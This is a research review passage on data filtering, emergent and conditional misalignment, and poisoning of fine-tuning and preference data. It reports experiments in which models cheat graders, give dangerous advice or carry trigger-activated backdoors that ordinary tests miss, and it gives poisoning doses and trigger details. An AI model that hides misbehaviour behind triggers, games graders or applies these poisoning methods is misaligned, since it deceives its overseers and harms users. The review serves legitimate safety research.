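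Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Shilov and colleagues measured how much text this took for models trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It took 85 million tokens to match an unfiltered model, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The biology articles had supplied about 137 million tokens, so relearning the subject took almost two-thirds as much text as the filter had removed. A model that had learned biology and then gone through an "unlearning" procedure needed only 13 million.

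Rathi and Radford's results are less reassuring about document filtering. Their largest model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up as a model that had gone through the same unlearning procedure. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was about 6.5. Removing medical tokens instead of whole documents raised Rathi and Radford's ratio to 13. The studies differ in subject and model size, so the gap between them has no single obvious cause. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on Evo 2, a model that learns from biological sequences instead of text, that fine-tuning it on the viral genomes left out of its training improved some abilities that could be misused.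 Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering.

Slow relearning may not prove that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that changing some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, while keeping its outputs identical, made it slower to fine-tune than their filtered model. The paper also proves that a model trained without any of the harmful data contains no information about that data. Such a model may still be able to do the harmful task, because safe text can teach the underlying skills.

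### Why removal has to go further than addition

Adding text can change a model's behaviour at 1% of the corpus because the corpus may contain little competing text, as when the new text describes AI systems that turn down a chance to seize power. Removing text works only if too little remains for a model to learn from, and opting out has the same problem.

Suppose a subject makes up 1% of a corpus. The table shows how much of that material a developer would have to remove under two invented assumptions about how much text a model needs to learn the subject.

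| Corpus | Text on the subject | Remove, if 50 million tokens are enough to learn it | Remove, if 0.01% of the corpus is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | 5 billion | 99% | 99% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 150 billion | 99.97% | 99% |

Shilov and colleagues think that a fixed amount is closer to the truth, citing the experiments on planted gibberish. If so, filters must become more accurate as corpora grow. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering became more effective in larger models need not contradict this, because they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. A larger filtered model can know more medicine than a smaller one and still be further behind its unfiltered counterpart. The risk of misuse depends more on what the model knows than on how far behind it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists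 whether larger models need more thorough filtering as an open question, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

The two methods also have different aims. For bomb-making, it is enough that the model doesn't know how, and a filter can achieve that without adding anything in place of the removed text. But a model in a dilemma has to choose an action, and removing stories about treacherous AI systems doesn't show it what a trustworthy one would do. This may be why the filtered model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on other studies, similarly finds that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

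## Does diluting harmful fine-tuning data with good data prevent misbehaviour?

No filter catches every bad example, so fine-tuning data usually contains some. Good data offsets these to some extent. Models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples often behave well in ordinary conversation, but they can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad examples. In one experiment, this misbehaviour got worse when researchers replaced most of the bad examples with good ones.

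### A narrow fault that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that isn't just a loss of ability.

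Faulty examples can enter a developer's data through poisoning or carelessness, and the smaller the share that does harm, the more examples the developer has to check. A random check of 100 examples will miss every bad one 0.6% of the time if 5% of the data is bad, but 37% of the time if 1% is bad. These figures assume that the checker recognises a bad example, which is not easy with subtly insecure code.

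Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues warn that the misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and these cut-offs. Comparing rates within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing them across studies.

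### Internal signs before visible misbehaviour

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. GPT-4o began to give misaligned answers when 25% of the examples (1,500) contained subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% (4,500) contained insecure code.

The researchers also looked for changes inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. After finding the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most, they raised and lowered each one to see how the answers changed. The most influential feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the misaligned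 models behave better.

This suggests how a narrow fault could spread. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web text about villains and domination. That fits Tice and colleagues' finding that documents about badly behaved AI systems can make a model choose misaligned actions more often.

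The toxic persona feature was already noticeably stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. They chose this feature because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, so the task would be harder for a developer facing an unknown fault.

### Ordinary questions and coding prompts

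A model may also score zero because the test used the wrong questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. They asked each model the usual eight questions, none of which concerned programming, once on their own and once with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

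| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In GPT-4o, 10% good data appeared to prevent misbehaviour on the ordinary questions, but even 80% did not prevent it with the coding prompt. With that prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the misalignment rate by less than three percentage points, and some misaligned answers still appeared at 5% insecure code, the lowest share that Dubiński and colleagues highlight.

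They call this conditional misalignment. It resembles a backdoor, except that nobody has to plant the trigger on purpose. Other coding-related wording also triggered the misbehaviour, and the same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model. After the researchers trained that model on bad security advice instead of code, it misbehaved when asked to explain things to a complete beginner.

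A test's overall score therefore depends on how many of its prompts happen to resemble the faulty data. If a fraction q of them do, the 20% mixture in GPT-4o would give a rate of at most about

q × 22.3% + (1 − q) × 0.4%

This is 0.6% if one prompt in 100 is coding-related and 2.6% if one in ten is. The apparent threshold for a harmful dose would move in the same way.

The choice of good data may explain why Wang and colleagues saw misbehaviour on ordinary questions at 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, so the model couldn't predict from a programming request which kind would follow. Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with chat, so the good answers followed only chat requests and every programming request was still answered with insecure code. A model can fit that dataset by misbehaving only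 when code is involved. The two teams also used different questions and graders, so this explanation is uncertain.

Adding good data of the same general kind does not prevent misbehaviour if some other feature distinguishes the good data from the bad. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, 8.7% of its answers to one question and 4.3% of its answers to another were misaligned. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

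The average rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates on some individual questions did not. When asked to name one wish, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers at an intermediate share than at a higher one. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the difference was larger than chance variation between runs would explain. A developer therefore can't assume that reducing the share of bad data will reduce misbehaviour on every prompt.

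### Good data afterwards

Good data seems to work better after the bad data than mixed in with it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on secure code after it had already trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. When they added the coding prompt to the test questions, the misalignment rate was only 0.41%, though that was about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The order of the data mattered more here than the overall share of insecure code, which was about 37% across both rounds of training. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start, a share of only 20% left a misalignment rate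 of 22.3%.

This is encouraging for a developer who can train on carefully checked data last, but the misbehaviour that remains is hard to find. Nearly all of it came from two of the eight questions, and only when they were asked with the coding prompt. Someone who didn't know that the bad examples were code would have little reason to try that prompt.

### Do models need good data to form a trigger?

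The good data in these mixtures could be teaching the model when to behave well. Saxena (2026) tested this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by leaving out the good data. Every fine-tuning example paired bad medical advice with a request containing the same formatting instruction, which served as the trigger.

| Model | Misaligned answers without the trigger | With the trigger |
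|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Models trained on bad advice with no trigger in the requests gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time, so the trigger hid the misbehaviour from ordinary tests without reducing it much. Adding good medical answers to the training data barely changed the rates, which were 0.2% to 0.5% without the trigger and 11.8% to 21.8% with it.

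Saxena's conclusion that mixing good and bad data plays no role in confining misbehaviour to a context is too strong. All three models had already learned in ordinary post-training to behave well in conversations without the trigger, so they may have had good behaviour to contrast with the bad data from the start. Good fine-tuning data also made a difference in another experiment, which Clarke and colleagues summarise. A model trained on 90 examples with a trigger adopted an unwanted persona whether or not the trigger was present, but when 3,000 harmless examples were added, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

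In other subjects, the misbehaviour was also less confined to questions with the trigger. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers to between 6% and 16% of questions without the trigger, compared with 1% to 3% after training on dangerous sports advice. Saxena suggests that models can't easily keep bad financial advice separate because ideas about money and risk run through so much of their general knowledge. These estimates are rough. All the finance and sports figures are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per condition and a difference of one answer between the lowest and highest sports figures.

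A reworded trigger can still cause misbehaviour. In the Qwen model, rewording the formatting instruction lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, still far above the rate without the instruction. Because the wording need not be exact, developers are more likely to find the fault in testing, but users are also more likely to trigger it by accident.

### When fewer bad examples do more harm

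Clarke and colleagues found a case in which replacing bad examples with good ones increased misbehaviour. Their bad examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks by exploiting how its work was graded. Each came with an instruction saying that passing the grader was the only goal. Developers use such instructions, called inoculation prompts, hoping that the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave normally without it.

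All the datasets had 970 examples. When every example showed cheating, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples (about 194) showed cheating, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. This increase was hidden under a normal assistant prompt, where the rate stayed at 4.5%.

The good examples in this mixture were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks. Replacing them with general instruction data gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Clarke and colleagues give the same explanation as for their German experiment, that similar tasks without the inoculation prompt teach the model to associate the prompt with cheating. The rates reported under the inoculation prompt are the highest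 each run reached during training, so the finished models' rates may be lower.

This complicates the advice to dilute bad data with good data of the same kind. Dilution works best if nothing in the prompts distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. If all the bad examples come from one supplier and share its formatting, adding similar good examples from elsewhere could turn that formatting into a trigger for the misbehaviour. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

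### Poisoned preferences

Developers also train models on preference data, in which each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. Developers then train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who labels the data dishonestly can try to corrupt the reward model and, through it, the main model.

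Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make Llama 2 models comply with any harmful request that contained a trigger. They relabelled part of a dataset of about 42,500 comparisons so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. Without relabelling, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73% of triggered tests. Relabelling 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) lowered this to 42.5%, and relabelling 5% lowered it to 28%.

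The main model was much harder to change. The backdoor appeared once the attacker had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, in models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. One reason is that the attacker cannot supply the answers in the second stage, so the main model has to produce a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reward it. Poisoning 3% was enough when the attack covered a single harmful topic, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

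Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisoned 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 models mention a chosen company, politician or political issue after a trigger. The attack's average success rate ranged from under 1% in one model to 82% in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Changing only the trigger, with the share of poisoned data fixed, raised the success rate on one Llama model from 5% to 97%.

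Fu and colleagues also varied the dose from 0.01% to 5%. For mentions of Tesla by that Llama model, they fitted the formula

ln f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share of the data. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change behaviour, but the formula points the other way at low doses. It gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poisoning, 0.07% at a dose of 0.1% and 0.25% at a dose of 1%. The frequency then climbs to 4.5% at a dose of 3% and 79% at 5%. This curve has no true threshold, but a developer watching for mentions of Tesla would see almost nothing until the dose reached a few percent.

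Later results also suggest that poisoning preference data is an inefficient way to change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train models on preference pairs, 10% of which were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both had learned to favour the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. DPO teaches a model to rate one answer above another, but the model may still rarely write the higher-rated answer.

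Clean preference data can even remove a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the example answers that a model learns to imitate produced the planted behaviour in over 90% of triggered tests. After DPO on clean pairs, the trigger had no measurable effect on the answers. However, the harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived a similar stage.

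### Counts or shares?

Wang and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr, and Fu and colleagues all varied the amount of bad data while keeping the dataset size fixed. The number of bad examples and their share of the data therefore rose together, so these results can't separate the effects of the two.

Rando and Tramèr nevertheless argue that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model processes. When they trained the main model for two passes with 3% poisoned data, it processed about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the two-pass run repeated the same 1,280 or so prompts, so it had fewer distinct examples. The result fits equally well with the idea that a backdoor requires a certain number of distinct examples.

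The fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues are better evidence, and they favour the count, but only when the added clean data is unrelated to the planted behaviour. Clarke and colleagues propose a simple statistical model for cases where the good examples closely resemble the bad ones. It estimates the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present as

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

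where nₚ is the number of bad examples, n꜀ is the number of good ones, and q measures how similar the tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

| Bad examples | Similar good examples | Share that is bad | Strength of the triggered behaviour |
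|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The last two rows have the same share of bad examples but very different results. In this model, the outcome depends on the number of each kind of example. There must be enough bad examples to teach the behaviour and enough similar good ones to tie it to the trigger. In the German experiment too, a given share of bad examples could produce a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. With 100,000 good examples, the model needed about 500 bad ones.

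The share of bad examples did matter at the lowest doses in that experiment. Once a batch contained fewer than one bad example on average, adding more good data weakened the effect, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula also treats all bad examples as equal, whereas *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others. Two datasets with the same number and share of bad examples can therefore have different effects, and removing the most influential examples, if a developer can find them, may help more than adding good data.
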